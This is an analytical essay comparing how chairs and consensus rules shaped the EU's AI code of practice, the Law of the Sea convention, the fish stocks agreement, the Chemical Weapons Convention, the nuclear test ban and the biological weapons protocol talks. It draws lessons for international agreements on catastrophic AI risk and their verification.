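The chairs' control of the wording may explain why the clauses on catastrophic risk survived. The clause on outside testing is the best evidence for this. The Act did not clearly require such testing, companies opposed the clause from the first draft to the third, and the chairs weakened it and then restored much of it. Under a consensus rule, one determined objector could have removed it on the last night of negotiations.

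The AI Act explains more of the code's remaining safety content. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* says that the Act requires companies to assess systemic risks, such as those from chemical and biological weapons and loss of control, so the chairs could hardly have left these out of the code. The EU's governments and Parliament had already decided to regulate such risks when they passed the Act by majority vote, which meant that no single government could block it. But the Act doesn't fully explain which risks the chairs made compulsory, because it also refers to discrimination and privacy, which they left off the list.

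The chairs' own views probably explain part of that choice. In their second draft, they say they selected risks partly because major international reports, including the interim version of the report that Bengio chairs, recognised them. The first draft also drew on the Bletchley declaration and the companies' Seoul commitments. Chairs with this much freedom protect what they consider important, so it matters a great deal who appoints them. If the AI Office had chosen thirteen specialists in discrimination law, they might have written a long section on hiring software and one line on loss of control.

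The third rival explanation is that companies tolerated strict wording because they could refuse to sign, which would make the code resemble a summit declaration. Yet the companies lobbied hard over the text, because the AI Office would judge them by it even if they did not sign. They also had some power as a group, since a code that no leading developer signed would have been nearly useless. That gave the chairs a reason to compromise with them in December.

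Refusal also has a greater downside here than at a summit. In the worked example of five states, E has no duties if it refuses. Meta refused to sign the code but must still meet every duty in Article 55. It gave up only a convenient way to show that it does.

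## The law of the sea and the fish stocks agreement

The Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea, which met from 1973 to 1982, gave its chairmen great control over the wording of the convention, as the EU did with the experts who wrote its AI code. One chairman used that control to strengthen a chapter on deep seabed mining, and the United States later refused to sign the convention. A state could avoid the new duties by refusing to sign, whereas Meta could not avoid its duties by refusing to sign the EU's code. In the 1990s, a diplomat who had worked on the convention chaired talks on fishing and got a disputed clause on caution into a treaty that states adopted by consensus.

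### One text instead of hundreds of proposals

About 150 states took part in the conference, which covered almost every use of the sea. According to the United Nations (2014), the conference's rules allowed a vote on substance only after a two-thirds majority had decided that all efforts at consensus were exhausted.

The previous major conference, in 1958, had started from a draft by legal experts, which stood unless the required majority rejected it. This time governments considered the subject too political to leave to lawyers, and the conference began with many rival proposals and no draft. In *Report by Mr. Andres Aguilar M., Chairman of the Second Committee*, Aguilar (1976) recalls that his committee, which dealt with coastal zones, condensed its share of the proposals at the 1974 session in Caracas into a paper on the "main trends", which still listed alternatives.

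The next session, in Geneva in the spring of 1975, was deadlocked for six weeks. According to Lake, in *Report on the Third Session of the U.N. Conference*, delegations then resorted to asking the chairmen of the three main committees to write one text each, although many doubted that the chairmen were the best people to do it. The chairmen had no instructions on substance and could choose among the proposals or write something of their own. When the session closed on 9 May, the president offered governments the texts only as a basis for study and negotiation (United Nations, 1975).

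| Text | Date | Who decided the wording |
|---|---|---|
| "Main trends" paper | 1974 | Nobody; it listed the alternatives |
| Informal single negotiating text | May 1975 | Each committee chairman for his own subjects |
| Revised single negotiating text | Spring 1976 | The same |
| Informal composite negotiating text | July 1977 | The president and chairmen together, but each chairman had the last word on his own subjects |
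| Later revisions | From 1979 | The same team collectively, for changes with wide support in plenary |

A single negotiating text has no status and commits nobody, as Buzan explains in *Negotiating by Consensus* (1981), but it still moves states away from their scattered starting positions and is likely to influence any final agreement substantially. In 1975, delegations that had been defending their own proposals had to ask for changes to texts written by the chairmen, who largely decided whether to revise them. Beesley wrote in *The Negotiating Strategy of UNCLOS III* (1983) that the conference gave the chairmen "tremendous powers" for which he knew no precedent. He was a Canadian ambassador who chaired the drafting committee, and he admired the result.

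The informal texts soon carried great weight. Oxman wrote in *The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea* that the 1976 revision might prove the most important document on the subject since the 1958 conventions. Aguilar responded to the texts' influence by refusing to offer new compromise wording at the second session of 1976, partly because another text issued on a chairman's authority might have confused delegations about the status of the existing one.

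### Engo's seabed chapter

Paul Engo of Cameroon chaired the First Committee, which dealt with the seabed beyond national limits. Parts of this seabed are covered with manganese nodules, lumps of rock that also contain nickel, copper and cobalt. In 1970 the General Assembly had declared these resources the "common heritage of mankind" without defining the phrase. Developing countries wanted an international Authority to do the mining, while industrialised countries wanted access for their companies.

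Negotiators compromised on a "parallel system". A company applying for a contract would name two sites. The Authority would award it one and keep the other for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. But the Enterprise had neither money nor technology, so delegations argued about who would supply them. Some industrialised countries thought the 1976 text could be a basis for agreement, but developing countries rejected it.

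Jens Evensen, the head of the Norwegian delegation, led an informal group that looked for compromises outside the official committees. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(1977)139* (1977) record that the group met in Geneva from 28 February to 11 March 1977 to discuss the seabed. Consultations in Geneva between the sessions produced a more detailed "mini-package", which covered the financing of the Enterprise. According to a United Nations document, Engo reported in May that "pragmatism has prevailed over idealism" on who would mine.

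In July the president and the three chairmen merged their texts into one. The United Nations' *Memorandum by the President of the Conference on document A/CONF.62/WP.10* (1977) sets out the rules they followed. The president stressed that each chairman bore full responsibility for his own part. A chairman could change it even where delegations had not reached substantial agreement, if he thought the change would help them reach it. Engo relied on this freedom. He required mining contracts to help the Authority fulfil its purpose, with specific mention of technology and money. He inserted many references to the transfer of technology, conceding that some might be unnecessary. He also proposed a new paragraph on what would happen if a later conference to review the system failed to agree.

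It is harder to establish how much of Evensen's work Engo discarded. Delegates did much of the real negotiating in private, and Beesley admits the conference's records are very incomplete. But delegations rejected the new seabed text, which is why Blavoukos and Bourantonis count Engo among the assertive chairs who failed.

Engo defended his wording at a 1982 symposium in Berkeley, published as *Perspectives on U.S. Policy Toward the Law of the Sea* (Buderi and Caron, 1985). He said he had written what he believed to be the general feeling, that companies would license their technology to the Enterprise only on request and on "fair and reasonable terms". He was also puzzled by the disagreement over the clause, because industry people had told him that companies would be eager to sell their technology. If so, developing countries hardly needed the clause, and industrialised countries had little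 reason to oppose it.

### The safeguard of 1978

At its next session, in April 1978, the conference limited a chairman's power to change the text. Changes were to "emerge from the negotiations themselves". Neither the president nor a chairman could introduce one on his own initiative unless he presented it to the plenary and it had "widespread and substantial support" there, enough to substantially improve the prospect of consensus (United Nations, 1978). The first version of the rule required a change to be acceptable to an "overwhelming majority" of the conference (United Nations, 1978). The adopted wording relies less on counting votes and more on the judgement of the people presiding.

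The conference also made the president and chairmen collectively responsible for revisions, which ended each chairman's right to the last word on his own subjects. It divided the seabed issues among three negotiating groups, and according to Oxman (1979) Engo chaired only the one on the Authority's organs. The timing of the new rules and the reference to "any single person" suggest that Engo's text prompted them, though the documents do not name him as the reason.

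The safeguard that stopped a chairman from adding a clause without support also made existing clauses harder to remove, including those that Engo had added the year before. In the Geneva weapons talks, a state that disliked a sentence could withhold its consent until it was removed. Under the 1978 rule, a state needed wide support to remove one. Such a rule gives good protection to clauses that most states want, whether or not they are wise.

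Delegations rewrote parts of the chapter under the new rule. Over several drafts, they restricted the technology clause to a limited period and to cases where the Enterprise could not buy equivalent technology on the open market. They also capped seabed production to protect countries that mined nickel on land. In any year, seabed mines could together produce no more than the growth in world nickel consumption over the five years before seabed mining began, plus 60 percent of the growth since then. If consumption had risen by 100,000 tonnes in those five years and by another 50,000 afterwards, the ceiling would be 130,000 tonnes. American and Canadian negotiators had worked out the first part of this formula themselves.

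Elliot Richardson, the American chief negotiator, wrote in *United States Interests and the Law of the Sea* (1978) that the negotiating text adequately met American concerns in most areas, including navigation. He wrote that the seabed chapter had improved that spring but remained "seriously deficient", and warned that the United States would not accept a treaty without further changes to that chapter.

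### The American refusal

On 2 March 1981, as delegates gathered in New York for what many hoped would be the last session, the new Reagan administration announced that it was not ready to conclude the treaty. Richardson, in *Law in the Making*, recalls dismay in the corridors. After a review, President Reagan set six conditions in January 1982, all about the seabed. He required, among other things, that the treaty not force private companies to transfer technology or let amendments bind the United States without its consent.

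At the Berkeley symposium, Leigh Ratiner, an adviser to the American delegation, explained American concerns about the seabed chapter. After a review conference, two-thirds of the parties could amend the chapter and bind the rest. Socialist states were guaranteed three of the 36 seats on the Authority's council. The United States was guaranteed none, although its taxpayers would guarantee a quarter of the Enterprise's credit. Ratiner also thought it a "tragic mistake" to have accepted the 1970 declaration, because others now treated "common heritage" as if its meaning had been settled then. Buzan's article gives other examples of vague wording in agreements on the sea, such as "peaceful purposes", which the same declaration left undefined.

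Engo had written new wording on both technology transfer and the review of the system in 1977. But his text was not the only reason the United States didn't sign the treaty. Ratiner said he had told American officials as early as January 1977, six months before the composite text, that the Senate would never approve the treaty, though he had lobbied for corporate clients in those years and was hardly neutral. Buderi writes in the introduction to the symposium volume that the Reagan administration wanted to retreat from compromises based on Henry Kissinger's 1976 proposals, and believed it could get most of the treaty's benefits without signing. A chapter that Richardson could accept might have allowed the conference to finish before the 1980 election, but that is speculation, and the Senate would still have had to approve the treaty.

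Twelve industrialised countries, among them Canada and Australia, tried to find a compromise. They set aside 66 pages of American amendments and worked until the last day on the changes they thought achievable. Beesley believed that they came very close, but most delegations would not renegotiate the chapter's basic principles after nine years of work.

The United States asked for a vote, and on 30 April 1982 the conference adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. When the convention opened for signature in December, 117 states signed it on the first day, but the United States did not.

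The majority had won its seabed chapter but not the participation of a country whose companies were likely to mine the seabed and whose government was expected to be a main source of funding. The UN Secretary-General therefore held informal consultations on the unresolved seabed issues from 1990 to 1994 (International Seabed Authority, 2022). These led to a 1994 agreement that rewrote the chapter, which governments had been unwilling to reopen before the vote. The convention came into force the same year.

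### Nandan and the precautionary approach

Satya Nandan of Fiji had made his name at the same conference, where he chaired the group that settled landlocked states' rights to fish and, with a British delegate, another that worked out the rules on straits. In 1993 he became chair of a UN conference on fish stocks that move between coastal states' 200-mile zones and the high seas, or that migrate long distances, as tuna do. Coastal states wanted strict rules on the high seas to protect the fish near their shores. Distant-water fishing states, whose fleets work far from home, did not want to be governed by the coastal states' interests.

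One disputed item was the precautionary approach, the principle that states should fish more carefully when the science is uncertain and should not use that uncertainty as an excuse for delay. The case for many catastrophic-risk provisions is similar, because they also call for governments to act before they have proof of harm.

Nandan circulated his own negotiating text at the end of the July 1993 session and consulted governments about it from August. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that governments had agreed on about 90 percent of it by the end of the year, but not on the precautionary approach. In March 1994 he revised the text in closed meetings with coastal and distant-water states. The first version of the revised section had no passage on the precautionary approach. A version dated 28 March added one but left out the references to thresholds and moratoriums that distant-water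 states had strongly opposed.

The Earth Negotiations Bulletin account is based on interviews with delegates, since observers could not attend. At Nandan's request, the reporters also did not name the governments that made statements in informal talks. We therefore know which bloc objected but not which states pressed hardest.

Removing the ban on fishing changed the draft less than it seemed to, because the passage still said that when a fishery exceeded its "reference points", states "shall" carry out recovery plans "immediately". A reference point is a measured limit, such as a rate of catch or a size of stock, at which managers have to respond. The European Union proposed an alternative text that referred to the annex in which a technical working group had reported on these limits. It wanted to keep the subject and link it more closely to the technical rules.

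States adopted the agreement by consensus in 1995. Article 6 makes the precautionary approach binding, and Annex II gives guidelines for setting reference points.

Several things probably helped the clause pass. Nandan dropped the automatic halt, which fishing states feared most, early enough that they did not have to attack the whole article. Experts handled the measurements separately, so delegates did not have to settle numbers for every kind of fish in the treaty itself. Moving content to an annex can mean losing it, but here a binding article still obliged states to be cautious. Delegates also argued hardest about a different issue, how rules on the high seas should fit with those in coastal waters. They praised Nandan for accepting other people's wording on that question, though some complained that he let the legal speeches go on too long.

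Fish stocks were also an easier subject than seabed mining. Fishing states need fish to catch, so they had some interest in caution, whereas American mining companies had nothing obvious to gain from the Enterprise. Nandan found wording that let reluctant states act on that shared interest while they were still negotiating, but good drafting could not have created the interest itself.

Engo's chapter also stayed in the text through five years of revisions and a vote. But a chair who keeps a clause in a draft still cannot make an absent power accept it, and the clause is much less useful if that power's companies own the technology. In the worked example of five states, the majority adopted a text well above E's limit, and E left. The same could happen to an AI treaty if the United States or China stayed out.

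A clause based on the fisheries approach could instead oblige governments to set danger limits for AI models and to act immediately when a model exceeds one, leaving measurement methods to a technical annex. It would not include an automatic ban on release, which the states with the leading developers would probably oppose, as the fishing states opposed moratoriums.

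## The Chemical Weapons Convention

The fish stocks agreement obliged states to be cautious but banned nothing outright. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which negotiators in Geneva had finished three years earlier, in September 1992, banned a whole class of weapons of mass destruction and let inspectors check compliance. Negotiators wrote it by consensus, and the United States, Russia and China all joined, so it is the best precedent for an agreed clause on catastrophic risk. They kept the ban almost intact during drafting but weakened the rules on surprise inspection somewhat.

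Gas caused about 1.3 million casualties in the First World War, some 100,000 of them fatal. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons but not their manufacture or storage, and about 40 states reserved a right to retaliate with them. A 1972 convention banned biological weapons altogether but provided very few ways to check compliance. Bernauer (1990) explains in *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* that the United States and the United Kingdom would not accept such a simple treaty for chemical weapons, partly because armies valued them more than biological weapons.

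### The rolling text

The talks took place in the Conference on Disarmament, a body of 40 states that included the five recognised nuclear powers. In 1984 its chemical weapons committee agreed on the structure of a joint draft, based on a treaty text that the United States had submitted that year. Delegates updated the joint draft, known as the rolling text, every year until January 1992.

Negotiators could put disputed provisions in brackets and record reservations in footnotes. A new clause usually began as an informal paper in a working group, then moved to an appendix of unfinished material, and later to the appendix containing the draft itself. Each step needed consensus. Unlike the chair of the later talks on autonomous weapons, the committee's chair could not simply choose the wording, and the position rotated among Western, socialist and non-aligned states.

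Such a text grows slowly, but objectors find it hard to remove a sentence. Brackets and footnotes on herbicides and tear gas stayed in the draft for years, so everyone could see what remained to be settled. Bernauer also credits the agreed structure with helping to "lock in" earlier results when the negotiations were otherwise making little progress.

While negotiations moved slowly, governments worked out how inspections would function. Finland had been publishing methods for detecting chemical agents since 1977, and in 1981 Norway began field experiments on how to investigate alleged attacks. Several states held trial inspections at their own sites. By the time the politics changed, negotiators had procedures to write into the treaty that had already been tested.

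### Von Wagner's text

The committee's mandate for 1992 was to aim for a final agreement that year. As late as 1989 the mandate had excluded the treaty's "final drafting", and the United States had opposed removing that exclusion.

Adolf Ritter von Wagner, a German ambassador, chaired the committee in 1992. On 18 May he circulated a working paper that combined the uncontroversial parts of the rolling text with proposed solutions for the rest. About a dozen developing countries answered on 4 June with eight papers of counterproposals. Five days later the committee assigned each disputed subject to one ambassador, who led the talks, and named others as "main advocates". On export controls, for example, an Algerian ambassador worked with the ambassadors of India and the United States. Von Wagner presented a complete draft without brackets on 22 June.

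He explained his choices in the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992). On most subjects, he wrote, he had only recorded what delegations had agreed or nearly agreed. Delegations still had no consensus on four subjects: the inspection of ordinary chemical plants, some details of surprise inspection, export controls, and the lists of chemicals. He wrote the solutions to these himself, after delegates had asked him for a chairman's draft. Engo had taken much more freedom with the seabed chapter in 1977.

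According to the Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1992), von Wagner told delegates that they could judge the draft's benefits and drawbacks only by looking at it as one package. He said that "everybody was equally unhappy" about the seats on the future executive council. Iran's delegate disagreed, calculating that a European state had more than a 20 percent chance of a seat and an Asian state less than 10 percent.

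Fourteen countries proposed joint amendments in July, and von Wagner issued a final revision in August. China, Egypt and Iran then put long lists of objections on record but let the text go forward. The Chinese delegate added that Beijing had not decided whether to sign. Russia objected to paying for the inspection of its own stockpiles, which it expected to cost $450 million, and said its government could not approve the text as it stood. Von Wagner left the article unchanged but read an explanation into the record that a preparatory commission would take up the costs.

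The committee forwarded the draft by consensus on 26 August, and the conference concluded its work on 3 September. The treaty opened for signature on 13 January 1993, and 130 states signed it that month, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1994). But a chair's text later failed to rescue talks on inspections for biological weapons, where the rolling text had around 1,400 brackets, according to the Acronym Institute.

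### The general ban

Under Article I, each party agrees "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, or to help anyone else do so. It must also destroy any chemical weapons it has and any factories for making them.

The ban is broad because of how Article II defines a chemical weapon. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. These chemicals count as weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose and held in types and quantities that fit it. The permitted purposes are peaceful uses such as industry and medicine, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that don't depend on toxicity, and law enforcement. A waterworks can therefore legally hold chlorine that would be a chemical weapon in an artillery shell.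 A government could not justify holding a hundred tonnes of nerve agent for medical research, because that is far more than the research would need.

The treaty also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, but they only determine what states must declare and open to routine inspection. The ban covers poisons that are not on the lists, including any invented in the future.

In 1974 Japan proposed banning only identified chemicals, with exemptions that would shrink as verification improved. States would then have had to keep bargaining over individual substances. In 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union reported from their bilateral talks that they both wanted a comprehensive treaty. Bernauer writes that this seemed to end the attempts at a partial ban.

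The ban grew during the drafting. Sweden wanted to prohibit military preparations for using chemical weapons, such as training, because a state that had prepared could rearm quickly after leaving the treaty. Critics said nobody could define or verify such preparations. The adopted article nevertheless prohibits "any military preparations to use chemical weapons", almost exactly the Swedish wording.

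The United States believed it could lawfully use herbicides to clear vegetation around its bases and tear gas in some wartime operations. Under a compromise reached in June 1992, Article I bans tear gas and similar agents as a method of warfare, but only the preamble mentions the existing prohibition on herbicides. Cuba and Iran regretted that the articles left herbicides out.

The other point was the deadline for destruction. In February 1992 Russia announced that it would have serious problems destroying its stockpile within ten years. Von Wagner kept the ten-year deadline but allowed a slower start and a possible extension, which Peru's delegate put at up to five years. Iran complained that the world would live with the "spectre of chemical weapons" for two more decades.

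### Surprise inspection from 1984 to 1992

A challenge inspection is one that a party requests because it suspects another of cheating. The American draft of 1984 was narrower than the phrase it became known for, "anytime, anywhere, without the right of refusal". States could not refuse inspections of government facilities, which would come after 48 hours' notice, but they could refuse inspections of other sites, because the American constitution forbids unreasonable searches. A panel of five states, including the two superpowers, had to initiate each mandatory inspection.

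This was a radical idea at the time. The superpowers had not yet carried out even routine inspections of each other's sites, according to a study published by the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation. A Soviet text reproduced by the Marxists Internet Archive called the draft a ploy to rule out further progress. The Soviet position changed in 1987. In an interview published by ADST, which collects the recollections of American diplomats, a negotiator remembers thinking his Soviet counterpart was joking when he offered surprise inspections within six hours.

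Delegations still disagreed about the details after the Soviet acceptance. According to von Wagner's note, some would give the inspected state only a few hours to prepare, others would give it 72 or 144 hours, and someone had suggested six months. Some wanted nearly unrestricted access, while others would, in exceptional cases, have offered only a flight over the site. They also disagreed about whether the executive council should approve each request. Von Wagner does not name the states behind these positions, but China, in its closing statement, called the inspections "extremely intrusive" and warned that states could abuse them.

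The result is in an annex to the treaty, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces as *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. The table shows the latest times the annex allows if the inspectors arrive with the minimum notice.

| Hours after the state learns which site is under suspicion | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| 12 | The inspectors arrive in the country |
| 24 | The state begins recording vehicles that leave the site |
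| 36 | The state accepts the requested boundary of the site or proposes a wider one |
| 48 | The inspectors reach the boundary |
| 120 | The inspectors get access inside the requested boundary, even if the state still disputes it |

The state normally has up to 48 hours to prepare, the same notice as in the American draft, and can gain another three days by disputing the boundary. Inspectors then have "managed access", under which the state may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and, in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to parts of the site. The state must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to chemical weapons.

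Five days is long enough to move a truckload of shells, though residues in soil and on surfaces are harder to remove. A more serious gap is that the inspected state may restrict the analysis of samples to chemicals on the three lists and their breakdown products. It could therefore insist on tests that would not identify an unlisted nerve agent, even though making one violates the ban.

In other respects the final rule is stronger than the American draft. It covers private sites as well as government ones, whether or not the state has declared them. The executive council can stop an inspection only within 12 hours, by a three-quarters majority of all its members, and only if the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The council has 41 members, so a suspected state needs 31 votes to keep the inspectors out. If the members disagree or do nothing, the inspection goes ahead,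 whereas it would not if the council had to approve it by consensus.

### Why the ban fared better

A state that does not want chemical weapons loses little by accepting a ban on them, but any state with military or commercial secrets has reason to worry about foreign inspectors. Von Wagner's note describes the problem as a balance between verification and the protection of sensitive information unrelated to chemical weapons.

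The superpowers, which had by far the largest stockpiles, had also both accepted a comprehensive ban by 1979, five years before the rolling text existed. They did not come close to agreement on surprise inspection until 1987. According to a retrospective published by Britain's foreign ministry, FCDO (2022), the end of the Cold War helped make the treaty possible.

Many delegates remembered recent attacks. According to NACWC's *Genesis and Historical Development*, an Indian government history, the talks gained new impetus in 1984, when the UN Secretary-General announced that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran. The OPCW (2020), the organisation that administers the treaty, also mentions the attack on the Iraqi town of Halabja in a fact sheet. The clearest evidence that these memories influenced the talks is Iran's position in 1992, when its delegate criticised the inspection rules,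 the destruction deadline and the council seats but said that Iran's desire for a convention would prevail.

The support of the chemical industry mattered most for routine inspections. openDemocracy reports that agreement on inspecting civilian plants was possible only because the global industry backed the talks. The treaty also limited the scrutiny companies faced. Plants that make no listed chemicals have to be declared only above certain production levels, 200 tonnes a year in the basic case, and von Wagner postponed their inspection to the treaty's fourth year. China still thought the rules covered too many plants, while Peru regretted that they would cover fewer than experts had hoped.

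Finally, the deadline put pressure on states that were holding out. France argued that there was no realistic chance of a better text and that failure would bring more chemical weapons, tighter export controls and even the use of force. In the worked example of five states, such consequences lower the value of having no agreement, so reluctant states accept more. These states also received an offer outside the treaty on 6 August, when the Australia Group, a set of countries that coordinate their export controls on chemicals, promised to review those controls with the aim of removing them for states that complied. However, haste had a drawback. Mexico supported the text but complained that real negotiation had stopped after the June draft and that the committee then "began to mark time".

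All these conditions were present at once, so the history cannot show which of them the treaty could have done without.

### The record since 1997

The convention entered into force in 1997. By July 2023 the parties had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. Russia finished in 2017, and the United States was the last to finish. Both missed the deadline, even with the extension that von Wagner had added for Russia's sake.

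No party had requested a challenge inspection, the convention's form of surprise inspection, when Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, called the step "uncharted territory". Syria joined the convention in 2013 and gave up the stockpile it declared, but in April 2018 a government helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on a residential building in Douma, killing about 43 people by Greengarden's account. The OPCW looked into the attack under its separate powers to investigate alleged use, and no party requested a challenge inspection of Syrian sites.

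No government has ever requested a challenge inspection. The threat alone may deter cheating, as the drafters hoped. But governments may also avoid requesting an inspection because finding nothing would embarrass them, and a threat that nobody carries out becomes less believable. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which compares security agreements to inform AI policy, lists the OPCW's authority to make challenge inspections among powers that played "crucial roles" in the effectiveness of their treaties. That is hard to demonstrate for a power nobody has used. The case is much stronger for the routine inspections of stockpiles and factories.

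### What carries over to AI

Published comparisons focus mostly on how the treaty is verified. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts it as one of only two major verified agreements outside the nuclear field since the Second World War. The other, on conventional forces in Europe, is now abandoned. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical inspections of data centres can often replace technical tools that do not yet exist. *Governing dual-use technologies* suggests giving extra decision-making power to the countries that lead in AI. The chemical treaty offers a precedent, since some of its council seats go, as a rule, to the states with the largest chemical industries.

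Managed access would be harder to apply to AI. Inspectors at a chemical plant can look for nerve agents while the owner covers unrelated equipment. At an AI company, inspectors may need to examine the same model and training code that the company wants to keep secret. They could count chips without seeing either, which is one reason the 2023 comparison focuses on rules for development that needs very large numbers of chips. But *Governing dual-use technologies* says that verification may also require access to code. Countries that insisted on covering their computers in 1992 would probably resist giving that access more strongly.

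The convention's general ban would work well as a model for rules on deliberate misuse of AI. A treaty could prohibit developing or supplying any AI system for making mass-casualty weapons and leave the list of models that need testing to an annex. New methods of building AI would not make the prohibition obsolete. This approach works badly for loss of control because the ban depends on intention, and a company whose model escapes its control will usually have built it for a permitted purpose. A ban covering that danger would have to be based on what a system can do, which nobody can measure as reliably as the toxicity of a chemical.

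Most of the conditions that favoured the convention in 1992 are also missing for AI. No AI attack has affected governments as the gassing of Iranians and Kurds did, and the United States and China have no common position on scope like the one the United States and the Soviet Union reported in 1979. Chemical companies could support the treaty because poison gas was a negligible part of their business, but the most advanced models are the main product of the companies that build them. Governments could still prepare as Switzerland, Spain and Australia did, by running trial inspections on their own territory before a treaty exists. A government could run one at a data centre without waiting for anyone's consent.

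## Agreements blocked by a few states

China, Egypt and Iran disliked the chemical weapons treaty in 1992, but they let the Conference on Disarmament send it to the UN. In 1996 India refused to let the Conference send on a ban on nuclear tests, so the ban's supporters took the text to the General Assembly for a vote. By then, states that wanted to ban landmines had begun to work outside their consensus forum. Supporters of inspections for biological weapons kept negotiating by consensus, and the United States rejected their text in 2001.

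### The test ban and the 44 states

The Conference on Disarmament began negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in January 1994. A 1963 treaty already banned tests everywhere except underground. The five recognised nuclear powers wanted to keep some explosions legal, such as very small ones or tests of a weapon's safety, but could not agree on which ones. *Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009) credits public anger at France's renewed testing in 1995 with pushing them to accept a ban on nuclear explosions of any size. Johnson had campaigned for a test ban at Greenpeace before reporting on the talks from Geneva, and so had a stake in that explanation. Still, the treaty's central clause was stronger than most delegates had expected.

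The negotiators left the question of which states would have to ratify the treaty until the final year. The same question had been settled at the end of the chemical weapons talks, and they expected that to happen again.

| Who would have to ratify | Supporters |
|---|---|
| Any 30 states | Japan |
| Any 60 states | Australia and Indonesia |
| 40 states, including the five nuclear powers | Sweden |
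| 65 states, including every state with nuclear reactors or research programmes | Russia |
| Every member of the Conference on Disarmament | Britain and France, at first |

The argument was about India, Israel and Pakistan, which had nuclear programmes and had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Britain, France, Russia and China did not want the ban to take effect until all three were bound by it. The British ambassador argued that requiring only a set number of ratifications would not guarantee that any of the states that mattered would join. The United States was content with ratification by the five nuclear powers, and suggested a conference that could waive the other conditions after two years if those five had ratified. Mexico called this proposal "multi-hostage taking", because each of the five would still have had a veto.

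Australia suggested copying a Latin American treaty on nuclear weapons that lets each ratifying state waive the conditions for itself and be bound at once. Other delegations thought this would not work for a treaty that relied on a shared monitoring network. In March 1996 Britain proposed a formula that in effect covered only the five powers and the three outsiders. Japan and South Africa feared that it would legitimise the three as nuclear states, while India and Israel complained of being singled out.

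Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the talks, presented a final text in June. Under its Article XIV, the treaty takes effect only after 44 named states have ratified it, among them India, Israel and Pakistan. According to UNODA's *History of the Treaty*, India objected that this clause had no precedent and was contrary to customary international law. It also objected that the nuclear powers had not promised to eliminate their weapons by a set date. In January it had proposed that the treaty take effect only if the nuclear powers committed to eliminate their weapons within ten years. India refused both to join a consensus on the text and to let the conference send it to the General Assembly.

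On 22 August Australia submitted an identical text to the UN General Assembly, where India had no veto. The Assembly adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Comprehensive nuclear-test-ban treaty*, 1996). India, Bhutan and Libya voted against it.

After the vote, India could no longer stop the treaty's adoption, but it could still stop the treaty from taking effect because the Assembly had adopted Article XIV unchanged. Amending the article would have reopened the bargain with the nuclear powers that had insisted on it. Johnson reports that a senior European diplomat called the article "Britain's Revenge".

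By July 2026, 188 states had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and 179 had ratified it, according to CTBTO (2026), the body that is setting up the treaty's monitoring system. Nine of the 44 states that must ratify the treaty before it takes effect had not done so: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. The number was also nine in 2009. Indonesia has ratified since then, but Russia revoked its ratification in November 2023. Russia cited the American failure to ratify, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The US Senate had rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48.

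The treaty has nevertheless had some effect. States have carried out nuclear tests only ten times since 1996, compared with more than 2,000 tests in the previous five decades, and only North Korea has tested in this century. The end of the Cold War partly explains the decline, because Russia, France and the United States had all suspended testing before the talks began. The monitoring network also works even though the treaty is not in force. When North Korea tested a small device in 2006, 20 stations detected it although the network was only 60 percent complete. However, nobody can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty takes effect, which matters now because in 2026 the United States accused China of having conducted a prohibited test in 2020.

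Johnson argues that the test ban's negotiators should have made it easier for the treaty to take effect and relied on political pressure afterwards. The NPT needed ratification by only three named states and any 40 others, and it took effect in 1970, although China and France did not join until 1992. The chemical weapons treaty needed ratification by any 65 states. Shortly before it took effect in 1997, the Clinton administration overcame opposition in the Senate by warning that the United States would otherwise be shut out of important posts and decisions. The same pressure might have worked for the test ban. But Britain, Russia and China might not have accepted the text without Article XIV, and the record does not show whether they were bluffing.

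### Biological weapons: staying in the room

In the 1990s the parties to the 1972 ban on biological weapons began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations of relevant laboratories and plants, visits to them, and investigations of suspected cheating. They worked by consensus on a rolling text that was still full of brackets in early 2001. The chair, Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, then replaced it with a composite text containing his own compromises, much as von Wagner had done for chemical weapons.

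On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not accept the text and that further drafting would not make it acceptable. He gave three main reasons. First, he said the measures would not catch a determined cheat, because the equipment for making a biological weapon is small and has ordinary uses. The measures might therefore create false confidence. Second, he said visits could expose the secrets of biotechnology companies and American defence research. Third, he said the protocol could weaken export controls on dangerous materials.

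Supporters replied that nobody had promised certain detection. They argued that declarations and visits would make cheating riskier and give governments a way to raise suspicions, which they would lack without a protocol. Tóth's text also let the host country limit what visitors could see. European governments with the same export controls as the United States were ready to accept the wording on exports. The strongest American objection was about detection, because a secret laboratory is much easier to hide than a nerve gas factory. But that objection applied equally to almost any inspection scheme for biology, so no redraft could have answered it.

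The other states could have finished the protocol without the United States but did not try. Without access to the world's largest biotechnology industry, inspectors would have visited mostly the wrong places. Negotiations on verification then stopped for 21 years.

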